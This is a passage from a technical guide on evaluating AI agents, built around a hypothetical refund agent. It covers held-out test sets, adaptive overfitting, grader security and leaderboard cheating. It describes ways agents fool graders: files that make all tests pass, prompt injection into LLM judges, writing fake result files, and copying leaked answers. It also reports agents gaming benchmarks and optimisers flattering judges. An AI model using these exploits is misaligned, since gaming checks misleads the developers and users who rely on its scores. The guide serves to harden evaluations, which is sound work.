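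The same experiments show how a search can fail without overfitting. When Nguyen and colleagues divided 64 trials equally among the four parts of the prompt, the search accepted no edits because each part had too few trials. The final prompt was identical to the original, yet it scored 65.7% compared with the original's 64.2%, because results vary between runs. A reader who didn't compare the prompts could mistake this difference for a small gain that generalized.

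The kind of edit matters too. General repairs to command handling are more likely to help with new tasks than a list of lessons about old ones, and HarnessCompass, which banned task-specific edits, did well. No study has yet compared these explanations by varying the number of tasks, their similarity and the permitted edits one at a time. Most of the favourable results come from researchers testing their own methods.

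The refund agent's conversations resemble one another more than terminal tasks do, so a rule to count the 30 days from delivery should help in many conversations outside the suite. But if all the simulated customers know their order number, new tasks written the same way will probably share that flaw, and an agent can pass them too without being ready for real customers.

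## Holding back, rationing and replacing test tasks

Suppose the refund team has expanded its suite to 200 tasks. To find out whether tuning also helps with conversations outside the suite, it divides the tasks into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | What developers may see | What they decide with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation set | 60 | scores and full transcripts | what to change next |
| Validation set | 60 | scores only | which version to keep |
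| Held-out test set | 80 | one score, after tuning ends | whether to release the agent |

The same limits apply to an automatic optimiser, which may read transcripts only from the optimisation set.

### Dividing a small suite

A random split can leave one kind of task out of a part. If 5 of 100 tasks involve payment timeouts and the team draws 25 at random, there is a 23% chance that it draws none of the five. Better-Harness therefore splits each behaviour category separately, as Trivedy describes. The categories have to reflect what a task tests. *How we build evals for Deep Agents* (Trivedy, Daugherty and colleagues, 2026) advises against a label such as "external benchmarks", because it hides that one public dataset tests retrieval and another tests tool use. For the refund team, "late claims" is a useful category, but "from the support queue" isn't, because it only identifies where a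 task came from.

Near-duplicate tasks belong in the same set. If the team spreads ten variants of the kettle complaint across all three sets, a prompt that fits kettles will also do well on the held-out variants, and the gain will look as if it carries over to new tasks. The same applies to tasks that share a template, a simulated customer or an original conversation. The team should group such tasks first and then, within each category, assign each whole group to one set.

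The parts need different numbers of tasks because they serve different purposes. The optimisation set only has to show which mistakes recur. If a mistake affects 5% of conversations and the tasks resemble those conversations, there is an 81% chance that it occurs at least twice in 60 tasks. HarnessCompass found changes that carried over with just 50 tuning tasks. A validation set has to be larger when the team compares more versions. With 60 tasks and as much random variation as in the comparison of versions A and B, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 6 points above its true level.

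The size of the held-out set limits how precisely the team can measure the final result. On 80 tasks, a pass rate of 70% has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, and the team can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more over the old version. With that many tasks, the team can tell when a large gain during tuning was mostly overfitting, but not when a small one was.

A suite of 50 tasks is too small to split into three useful parts. If 15 of them form the held-out set, each one changes the held-out score by almost 7 percentage points. A team tuning by hand may do better to use all 50 for development and write new tasks shortly before release, when it needs an independent result.

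### How decisions use up a held-out set

Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 65% and the team will release it only if it scores at least 70% on the 80 held-out tasks. The agent has a 21% chance of passing by luck. If it fails, the developers make a few changes and try again. If the changes make no difference and the results are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of five versions passes. The team then reports a held-out score of at least 70%, even though it has used the held-out tasks to choose a version, as it would use a validation set.

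The held-out set is now being reused adaptively, like the tasks used for tuning. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a company that tests improvements on an internal benchmark before putting them into production. After enough rounds of tuning and selection on the same data, the benchmark can become unreliable.

Scores alone can reveal much of a test's hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attacker who submits random yes-or-no answers to a machine learning competition, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 hidden answers and 200 random submissions, the combined answers would get nearly 80% right on the test but do no better than chance on new questions.

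Honest work can have a similar effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout. A classifier built from 500 such attributes scored over 63% on both sets. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, testing on it could no longer show that they were useless.

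### Reporting only clear improvements

Competition hosts have long tried to limit this leakage. For its public ranking, Kaggle restricts how often participants can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. Blum and Hardt propose an algorithm called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the best reported score by a set margin $\eta$. For each version of the agent, the evaluation harness follows these steps:

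1. Run the version on the hidden tasks.
2. If its score exceeds the best reported score by more than $\eta$, round the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and report it.
3. Otherwise, repeat the best reported score.

With 100 hidden tasks and a margin of 5 points, a run might look like this:

| Version | Actual score | Score needed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | any | 70% |
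| 2 | 74% | above 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | above 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 79% | above 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | above 80% | 80% |

The developers learn only that versions 2 and 4 didn't improve enough, so they can't build on a gain of two or three tasks that may have been luck.

This works because the Ladder greatly reduces the number of possible histories of results. If the harness reported exact scores for 20 versions on 100 tasks, there would be about $10^{40}$ possible sequences. With the Ladder, the reported score can only stay the same or rise in steps of at least 5 points, which leaves at most about $10^{11}$. Fewer histories mean fewer ways for the developers' choices to depend on these particular tasks. For $n$ tasks and $t$ versions, Blum and Hardt prove that the probability of the reported score differing from the best true score so far by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

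$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log\tfrac{4t}{\eta}+1\right).$$

With a well-chosen margin, the largest error grows only with the cube root of $\log(tn)/n$. For an ordinary leaderboard under the majority-vote attack, the error grows with $\sqrt{t/n}$, so additional submissions increase it much more.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a variant that sets its own margin. It reports a new score if the gain is larger than one paired standard error. For versions A and B, the standard error was 4.3 points, so B's 5-point lead would qualify even though it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The rule is lenient, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level.

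In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the self-adjusting Ladder kept the bias small, while Kaggle's method gave badly inflated scores. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so this mainly shows that the Ladder wouldn't have disrupted it. They suggest the Ladder may also explain why reused test sets often hold up, since an analyst who checks only whether a new version clearly beats the previous best is following much the same rule.

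### Answering only when the two sets disagree

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, uses the optimisation set to answer as many questions as possible. The developers can inspect that set freely, so repeating its score reveals nothing new. The algorithm starts with a threshold $T$ and a budget for the number of times it may reveal information about the holdout. For each version, it follows these steps:

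1. Calculate the difference between the version's scores on the optimisation set and the holdout.
2. Add random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is within the noisy threshold, report the optimisation score.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout score with some random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Here is an invented run with a threshold of 8 points and a budget of two:

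| Version | Optimisation score | Holdout score | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 71% | 9 points | 74% | 2 |
| 2 | 81% | 76% | 7 points | 81% | 2 |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 10 points | 71% | 1 |
| 4 | 86% | 74% | 6 points | 77% | 0 |

The answer for version 2 is 5 points above the holdout score, an inaccuracy that comes with revealing so little. The developers learn from the answer for version 3 that much of the apparent gain was overfitting. Version 4 uses up the budget, so any further version needs a new holdout.

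The noise prevents developers from working out how individual tasks affected the answer. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person's data. If no single task can change the answers much, a developer can't use them to tailor the agent closely to the holdout tasks. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the holdout.

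The guarantee is strong for large datasets. With high probability, every answer stays within a chosen error of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

### What is left of the guarantees with 200 tasks

Neither guarantee is much use for an agent suite. With 200 tasks, 20 versions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is at most 53 points, even with the best choice of margin. A tighter count of the possible histories reduces that bound to about 32 points. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points, their formula requires about 28,000 tasks, and the theorem for Thresholdout requires about 3.4 million with 20 versions and a budget of three. If five developers each have their own account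 on the Ladder, the bound in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) requires five times as many tasks as it does for one.

These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors are usually much smaller. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their own experiment. But practical settings don't suit small suites either. Gradient Flow's *3 ideas to add to your data science toolkit* reproduces a short Thresholdout program that Hardt presented at a conference. For 100 tasks, its threshold averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 10. If a version scored 90% on the optimisation set and 65% on the holdout, the program would report 90% about 69% of the time.

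Both guarantees also assume that the tasks are independent samples of the conversations the agent will handle, which isn't true of ten kettle complaints written by one developer. They cover only the information in the reported answers, and an optimiser that reads held-out transcripts gets far more information than that.

A simpler result from Dwork and colleagues is more useful to a small team. If everything developers have learned from the holdout fits into $k$ yes-or-no answers, the chance of a misleading result on the next check is at most $2^k$ times what it would be on fresh tasks. For example, an agent with a true pass rate of 65% or lower has at most a 0.26% chance of scoring 80% or more on 80 fresh tasks. After three yes-or-no answers, the bound for the next version rises to about 2%. After ten, it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the risk.

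An exact score on 80 tasks can take 81 different values, so reporting one weakens the bound about as much as six yes-or-no answers. The refund team can use its held-out set several times if it asks only "Did this version reach 70%?" and fixes in advance how often it may ask. Blum and Hardt's margin is still a sensible rule for the validation set, where the team needs many more answers and doesn't depend on a formal guarantee.

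### Adding new tasks

Eventually, the team needs new held-out tasks. Failures in live use are a good source, and Trivedy considers conversations in which the user corrected the agent especially valuable. But a set made only of the current agent's failures favours the next version. For example, if the team adds 20 conversations that the agent failed but had a 50% chance of passing, the same agent would pass about ten on a rerun. A new version that was no better would therefore appear to fix about ten failures. The team can avoid this by rerunning the old agent on the new tasks and including ordinary conversations as well as failures.

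New tasks can start in the held-out set. After they have influenced a few release decisions, the team moves them to the optimisation set and replaces them with newer ones. Developers can then learn from the transcripts, so holding a task back only delays its use in development.

New tasks also help when the model itself may have memorised old ones, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. If the team records when it wrote each task, it can compare scores on tasks written before and after the model's training data ended. A lower score on the later tasks may mean that the model memorised the earlier ones, or that the later ones are harder. The team can check by running an older model whose training data ended before either group was written. If the older model shows the same drop, difficulty is the more likely cause.

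Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it, because people copy files and logs into other places. A leak marker, often called a canary string, is a long random string placed in every test file and nowhere else. Developers of language models can exclude documents that contain it from their training data. The refund team can also search the agent's prompts, memory and code for the string to check whether an optimiser copied a held-out file. Finding no match doesn't rule out copying, since someone may have copied the task without the marker. The team can therefore also search for invented details from the tasks, such as order number 48213, which a general prompt would have no need to include.

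### Version numbers

Adding or removing tasks changes the score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. The team replaces 20 tasks that the agent always passes with 20 new ones, and the agent passes five of those. Its score falls to 65%, but it still passes 60 of the 80 tasks that are in both suites.

Readers can use a version number such as "refund suite 2.0" to see which scores are comparable. The team should also change the number when it alters a grader, a time limit or the model that plays the customer. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points, although the agents had not changed. To relate scores from two versions of a suite, the team can run the current agent on both and report its results on the shared tasks separately.

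### Saturated tasks and who looks after them

As an agent improves, more of the suite's tasks stop being informative. Anthropic calls a suite saturated when the agent passes all of its solvable tasks. Large improvements can look small well before then. If a new version halves the failure rate from 4% to 2%, it passes only one more task on average in a suite of 50. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's single-attempt coding evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, so it built a new set of agent evals.

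Anthropic recommends moving tasks the agent has mastered into a regression suite, which checks that the agent can still do them. The pass rate should be near 100% on this suite but start low on tasks that guide development. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate suites for measuring quality and catching regressions.

A regression suite needs an alarm that ordinary variation rarely sets off. If the refund agent passes each of 70 mastered tasks 97% of the time, the team can run every task five times and investigate any that fails at least three times. An unchanged agent would trigger this alarm in fewer than 2% of full suite runs, while a task whose success rate had fallen to 30% would trigger it 84% of the time. Each full run takes 350 trials, so the team might do one only before a release.

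LangChain removes saturated evals more readily. Trivedy argues that a suite shouldn't keep growing. Developers tend to change the agent whenever an eval fails, so an eval for behaviour that no longer matters can push the agent in the wrong direction. Trivedy and colleagues also leave basic software tests out of the score because every model passes them. Deleting such tasks saves money and makes percentage differences look larger, but it doesn't make a comparison between two versions more precise, because only tasks on which their results differ help show which is better. To make the comparison more precise, the team has to replace the deleted tasks with harder ones.

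The two companies organise the work differently:

| | Anthropic | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | an evals team owns the infrastructure; product teams and domain experts write most tasks | the whole team shares responsibility |
| Mastered tasks | move to a regression suite | often removed, but some remain as regression tests |
| Keeping tasks understandable | two experts should reach the same verdict | each eval has a written explanation and behaviour tags |
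| Guarding against overfitting | people read transcripts; graders should resist shortcuts | separate holdout set, plus human review of changes |

Anthropic tried several arrangements before settling on a dedicated team. It encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks because they know what users need. At LangChain, anyone on the team can open the recorded eval runs, investigate a failure and reconsider whether the eval is useful. This makes problems easier to find, but it would also let developers read held-out transcripts if those were stored in the same place. Anthropic's guide doesn't discuss held-out sets. Under either arrangement, the refund team would need one person to control access to its held-out set and record each use. A support manager who doesn't edit the prompt would be a good choice.

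### Measures kept out of tuning

A team can hold back measures as well as tasks. The refund team might tune the agent against database checks and a judge's verdict on clarity, while an experienced support worker grades 30 transcripts a month. Nobody changes the agent to raise her grades. If the other scores rise and hers fall, the team has evidence that tuning has gone wrong in a way its usual graders miss. Adding held-out tasks wouldn't reveal this if the same graders scored them, because those graders would make the same mistakes.

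OpenAI applies this idea to the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade people or software monitoring it.

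Such separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI exposed the reasoning to some of its graders, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A reserved signal can also become less informative without anyone tuning on it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect monitoring models through their reasoning to become harder as the models become more capable.

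Reserving a measure deprives the team of information that could improve the agent. A fault that affects 2% of conversations has a 98% chance of appearing in 200 tasks but only a 70% chance of appearing in the 60 that developers may read. The support worker's comments might also suggest better changes than any database check. Holding back much of this information makes little sense for a new agent with obvious faults. It becomes more worthwhile as those faults disappear and an automatic optimiser tries more versions, because further gains are then more likely to come from luck or weaknesses in the graders.

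Sometimes the team has to use a reserved signal. If a held-out transcript shows the agent refunding a customer without verifying their identity, the developers should fix the fault immediately, move the task to the regression suite and write a replacement. For less urgent problems, they can use the support worker's grades only to decide whether to stop or return to an earlier version, and look for the cause in transcripts she hasn't graded. They then learn only a few yes-or-no answers from her grades, which stay useful for longer. If they instead keep editing the prompt until her grades recover, they are tuning on her judgement too and need another independent measure.

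## Security flaws in graders and how to repair them

Held-out tasks and reserved measures protect a score only if the agent can't change its own grade. The refund agent can do little to change its grade because it acts only through tools such as `process_refund`. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs Python code so the agent can analyse long order histories. If that code runs on the machine with the test database and the answer keys, the agent could read the key for Dana's task or write a $64 refund directly into the database. Writing the refund there would make the database check pass even though no payment went out.

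Coding agents have this kind of access in most benchmarks. The evaluation harness has to run a program to find out whether it works, and the program can then interfere with the environment where the grader collects its evidence. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container and grades the patch from the test output. Before running the tests, it restores the official test files but leaves other files the agent has added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding one nine-line file can turn every test result into a pass.

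A grader for agents that run code has to stay accurate even when that code interferes with it, so it must be designed as a security boundary. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the agent, its files and every environment that runs its code as untrusted. This makes sense even if nobody intends to cheat, because an optimiser that tries many versions can find a loophole by accident and keep it for the higher score.

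### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

1. Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
2. Answers shipped with the test: the agent can find the reference answers in its own files or online.
3. Remote code execution: the grader runs text supplied by the agent as code.
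4. Prompt injection: the agent's answer contains text that an LLM judge follows as an instruction.
5. Weak string matching: the grader accepts any answer that contains the expected word or number, even among many wrong ones.
6. Gaps in the evaluation logic: the scoring code skips a check or counts an error as a pass.
7. Trust in untrusted output: the grader relies on a log or result file that the agent could have written.
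8. Excessive permissions: the agent has access that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights.

Flaws from different classes can combine. For example, unnecessary internet access may do no harm until someone publishes the answers. Wang and colleagues wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions, to help developers find such problems before release. The questions include whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container and whether crashed tasks still count towards the total.

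### What the BenchJack audit found

Going through such a checklist by hand takes a lot of work, so Wang and colleagues automated the audit. Their system, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through three stages:

1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where the grader handles anything the agent can influence.
2. It searches for the eight classes of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
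3. It writes an exploit, runs it, examines the tasks on which it failed and improves it.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and may not alter it beforehand. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each. On nine, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks. The exploits are stronger evidence than the 219 flaws because BenchJack ran them, whereas some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

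These results show that such scores were possible, not that anyone obtained a published score this way. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't test whether frontier models use these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for models to construct. Also, BenchJack was searching for exploits and could read the grader's code.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models only the task description, not the grading code, and asked them to pass without solving the task. At least one model succeeded on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of Terminal-Bench, and its access to the code probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure measures how often an agent cheats when asked to do the task properly, though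 agents have cheated in actual runs. An automatic optimiser that can read the evaluation harness has much the same information as BenchJack, so the refund team should not give it access to the grading code.

### Repairing a grader by attacking it

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark, then let BenchJack attack the repaired version. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones. These are the shares of tasks it could still pass after one round of repairs:

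| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | agent could write the result file in advance |
| MLE-bench | 99% | hidden labels could be recovered from public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | agent controlled the container that ran the tests |
| SkillsBench | 90% | agent controlled the container that ran the tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | agent's code could still write the test output |
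| NetArena | 69% | agent's code ran inside the grader's own process |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | clean-up missed some of the agent's files |
| OSWorld | 8% | "impossible" was accepted after three idle steps |
| WebArena | 6% | one answer could list many possible answers |

AgentBench, which is not in the table, also improved by more than half. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds in total on AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena. They report that the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on these four, although AgentBench started at only a third. The share reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits there, but a stronger attacker still might.

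Most of the other benchmarks were hard to repair because the agent could alter what the grader reads. On Terminal-Bench, the repair put a secret code around the test output to show that it came from the real test run. But the agent had full control of the container and could replace the program that launched the tests, so its false results also had the correct code around them. Repairs like this make cheating harder but don't prevent it. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader's evidence came from a process, user account or container separate from the agent's. MLE-bench needs a different repair because the agent can look up the hidden labels in a public dataset, which isolation doesn't prevent.

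Repairs can also make a grader reject good work. Zhong and colleagues therefore use one agent to attack the grader, another to repair it, and a third to try to solve the task honestly. They keep a repair only if the honest solution still passes. In their experiment on KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics processors, they left out the third agent and checked repairs against one reference solution. The final grader blocked every attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose attacks had previously succeeded 76% of the time, but it also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had disabled a standard way of loading custom code, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use it. After the repairing agent relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

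On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the complete loop cut the success rate of Gemini's attacks from 39% to 17%. But even with the third agent, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. On one task, a new test rejected solutions that changed the mathematical objective in a legitimate way. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container this looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

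### Keeping the verdict out of reach

Code can't protect a grader on a machine the agent controls, so later systems separate the grader from the agent before making other repairs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) starts its attack-and-repair loop from a grader that already runs apart from the agent. But a separate container only partly solves the problem if the grader runs the agent's code in that container and reads the verdict from it too.

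SplitBench, built by Houlamy and colleagues, also separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks is to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. SplitBench copies the agent's files into a fresh environment and runs the expression there. A trusted program outside that environment holds the expected answer and checks the result against it, so a false report that all tests passed has no effect.

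AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the coding benchmark DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. In 1,374 comparisons by Houlamy and colleagues, the old and new graders gave the same work the same verdict 98.7% of the time. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but the SplitBench result is weaker evidence than it seems because a converted task had to reject its attacks before joining the collection.

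In a separate, more informative test, Houlamy and colleagues gave an attacker the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the attacker's 168 completed attempts. None of the other 42 exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, but 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which a secure grader can't fix. One task is to find the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in a file. The attacker passed by writing out every number below ten million.

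SplitBench can't grade a task whose result is a running service, and most of its DeepSWE conversions still accept reported results for tests of existing features. A simpler option for the refund team is to keep the database and the answer keys on a machine that the Python tool can't reach, so that the agent can change a record only through the shop's own tools.

### Judges under optimisation

Isolation can't fully protect an LLM judge, because the judge has to read what the agent writes. The Agent-Eval Checklist recommends marking where the agent's text begins and ends, removing anything that resembles an instruction, and comparing the judge's verdicts with rule-based checks. The first two measures help against prompt injection, but they don't stop an agent from raising its score merely by using wording the judge favours.

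*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a self-improving loop in which an optimiser rewrote the prompts of agents that check contract clauses against a policy. The agent had to explain each decision, and an LLM judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser arrived at a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

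Another loop was supposed to improve a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the evaluation harness filled in a 3 each time. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop selected the broken prompt.

Better instructions to the judge helped little. Over six rounds, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings for 54 code repositories. With the original rubric, 25 ratings matched exactly. Stricter definitions, limits on the scores for serious defects and added verification steps kept the number of matches between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, Wahi made the judge write its explanation before the score instead of after, and 28 ratings matched.

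Wahi concludes that restricting the form of the judge's output works better than refining the rubric. The evidence that refining the rubric didn't help is stronger than the evidence that restricting the output did, since three more matches in a single run could be luck. A language model also produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so the experiment mostly measured agreement with another model.

Wahi's response was to let fixed rules overrule the judge. Let $S$ be the current prompt and $p$ a proposed change. The loop applies the change only if

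$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S\oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

$M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes four mechanical checks. They limit the number of edits and of added examples, forbid instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works with the harness and specifies the same output format. $T(p)$ is the verdict of an LLM judge that reviews the text of the change, and $R$ is the pass rate on the tuning tasks. The judge's approval doesn't count if a mechanical check fails.

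In roughly fifty iterations, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of them before a rerun showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. (The 13 also include the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that a person caught it.)

The rule is still vulnerable when an LLM judge also determines $R$, because the stock passage raised the pass rate for explanations and none of the four checks detects flattering wording. Fixed rules offer much better protection when they test the result itself. If code has to confirm the identity check, order and amount, a trial that refunded the wrong order fails regardless of the agent's wording.

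Wahi's paper is one developer's account of internal systems that outsiders can't rerun. It covers a single model family, mostly single runs, and suites of 9 to 100 cases. It is good evidence that an optimiser can exploit a judge in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Three checks before trusting a suite

A team can find many faults in its graders without a full audit by running three deliberately bad agents. Suppose 25 of the refund team's 50 tasks should end in a refund, 15 in a refusal and 10 in a handover to a human.

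| Agent | What it does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | ends the conversation at once | 0% |
| Answers at random | refunds, refuses or hands over by chance | the chance level, calculated in advance |
| Gives a known-wrong solution | for example, refunds $64 on the wrong order | 0% |

These checks find loose grading, not security flaws. The nine-line exploit on SWE-bench Verified could survive all of them.

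If the grader only compared databases, an agent that does nothing would pass all 15 refusal tasks and score 30%. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in the airline part of τ-bench. In the retail part, their do-nothing agent scored 6.0%, while *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty transcript satisfies 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%). Once the grader also checks that the agent read the policy and explained the refusal, a do-nothing agent should score zero. Any higher score points to a fault in the grader or to data left over from an earlier trial.

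The expected score of a random agent depends on what the grader checks. If it checks only the type of decision, the agent should pass a third of the tasks. If it also checks that refunds have the right order and amount, the agent should pass almost none of the 25 refund tasks and about 8 of the other 25, for a score of around 17%. Results vary, so the team should run the agent several times and look at each task separately. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural experiments, tightened two criteria, dropped one and replaced another after an earlier run showed that random answers passed too easily. It then ran a random agent ten times per task, and every criterion had a pass rate below 50%.

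An agent can also exploit a grader by giving every plausible answer at once. Zhu and colleagues point out that some τ-bench tasks require only that the response contain a short text such as "4", so an agent can pass by returning all the data it has. Such an agent should score zero. Testing the grader with an agent that acts at random might not reveal this flaw.

To create known-wrong solutions, the team can copy the reference solution for Dana's task and change one thing in each copy. One version skips the identity check, another refunds $46 instead of $64, and a third promises a refund without issuing it. Code graders should reject every wrong version and still accept the original. An LLM judge with a TNR of 0.70 would pass about 30% of the wrong versions, though it may catch these obvious mistakes more often than real ones. Mistakes that the graders accept may survive tuning, because fixing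 them doesn't raise the score.

Wahi also recommends including a canary case, a task that no honest agent can pass. For example, the answer key could require a confirmation code that appears nowhere in the agent's material, so a pass would strongly suggest that the agent had reached the key. The idea came from a faulty contract task whose key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had copied stored answers passed it. The refund team should leave the canary case out of the score and the optimisation set, or a developer may spend days trying to make the agent solve it.

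## Cheating in actual runs and how it is detected

With BenchJack's exploits, agents could get near-perfect scores on well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks. Evaluators have also found cheating in ordinary runs, where nobody had asked the agent to look for loopholes.

The model is reward hacking if the refund agent uses its Python tool to open the answer key for Dana's task and copies the amount. In harness-level cheating, the agent harness gives the model answers or test code it shouldn't have, whether or not anyone intended it. This happens, for example, when someone has pasted the answer key into the prompt. The model may then follow every instruction it receives and still get a meaningless score.

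### Answers in the harness

Outside developers submit their agents to Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, and the maintainers have named three agents that broke the rules. OB-1, from OpenBlock, ran with altered time limits on the first version of the benchmark. Its developers said they hadn't known this was forbidden and resubmitted. OB-1's program also contained encrypted solutions, so the maintainers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock publicly apologised. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder as part of the agent's setup. Its developers said this happened by accident when they adapted code from their own automated testing. The maintainers removed Pilot too, but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

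The third agent, ForgeCode, begins a task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several trials, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers set the scores of those trials to zero but didn't announce a removal, and their notice includes no reply from ForgeCode's developers. The case falls between the two kinds of cheating because the agent found the answer during the run, but the harness then passed it on as guidance.

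Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, searched for such cases across thousands of transcripts. Their method first groups similar transcripts into clusters. An agent then searches the collection for violations, using the clusters to decide where to look.

Comparing transcripts can expose cheating that looks harmless in any one of them. If the refund agent issues a refund of exactly $64 before looking up the order, the customer may have mentioned the price. But someone should check the prompt for answer keys if the agent refunds the right amount before the lookup in 40 out of 5,000 conversations. A reviewer reading one transcript at a time might excuse each of the 40, and reading all 5,000 closely would take far longer than examining one suspicious group.

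Stein and colleagues found cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks, including the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2. When the researchers replaced one entry's affected runs with clean ones, its score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, a difference of about nine tasks on an 89-task benchmark. By comparison, Meta-Harness's automated search improved on a strong hand-built harness by 1.7 points. A team choosing a harness from the leaderboard could therefore have mistaken leaked answers for a much better design. The true count may be higher than 28, because this kind of search can't rule out cheating in the remaining submissions.

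How the answers got into the harnesses is less certain. Stein and colleagues conjecture that coding agents built the harnesses and put the answers in. This is plausible because a developer who gives a coding agent the benchmark's files and asks it to raise the score has set up much the same loop as harness evolution, and copying the tests into the setup is an easy way to raise the score. But the known cases don't confirm it. QuantFlow's explanation fits a mistake by either a person or a coding agent, and the maintainers' notice doesn't identify who wrote the encrypted solutions into OB-1. The edit history of each harness would be better evidence.

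### What government evaluators found

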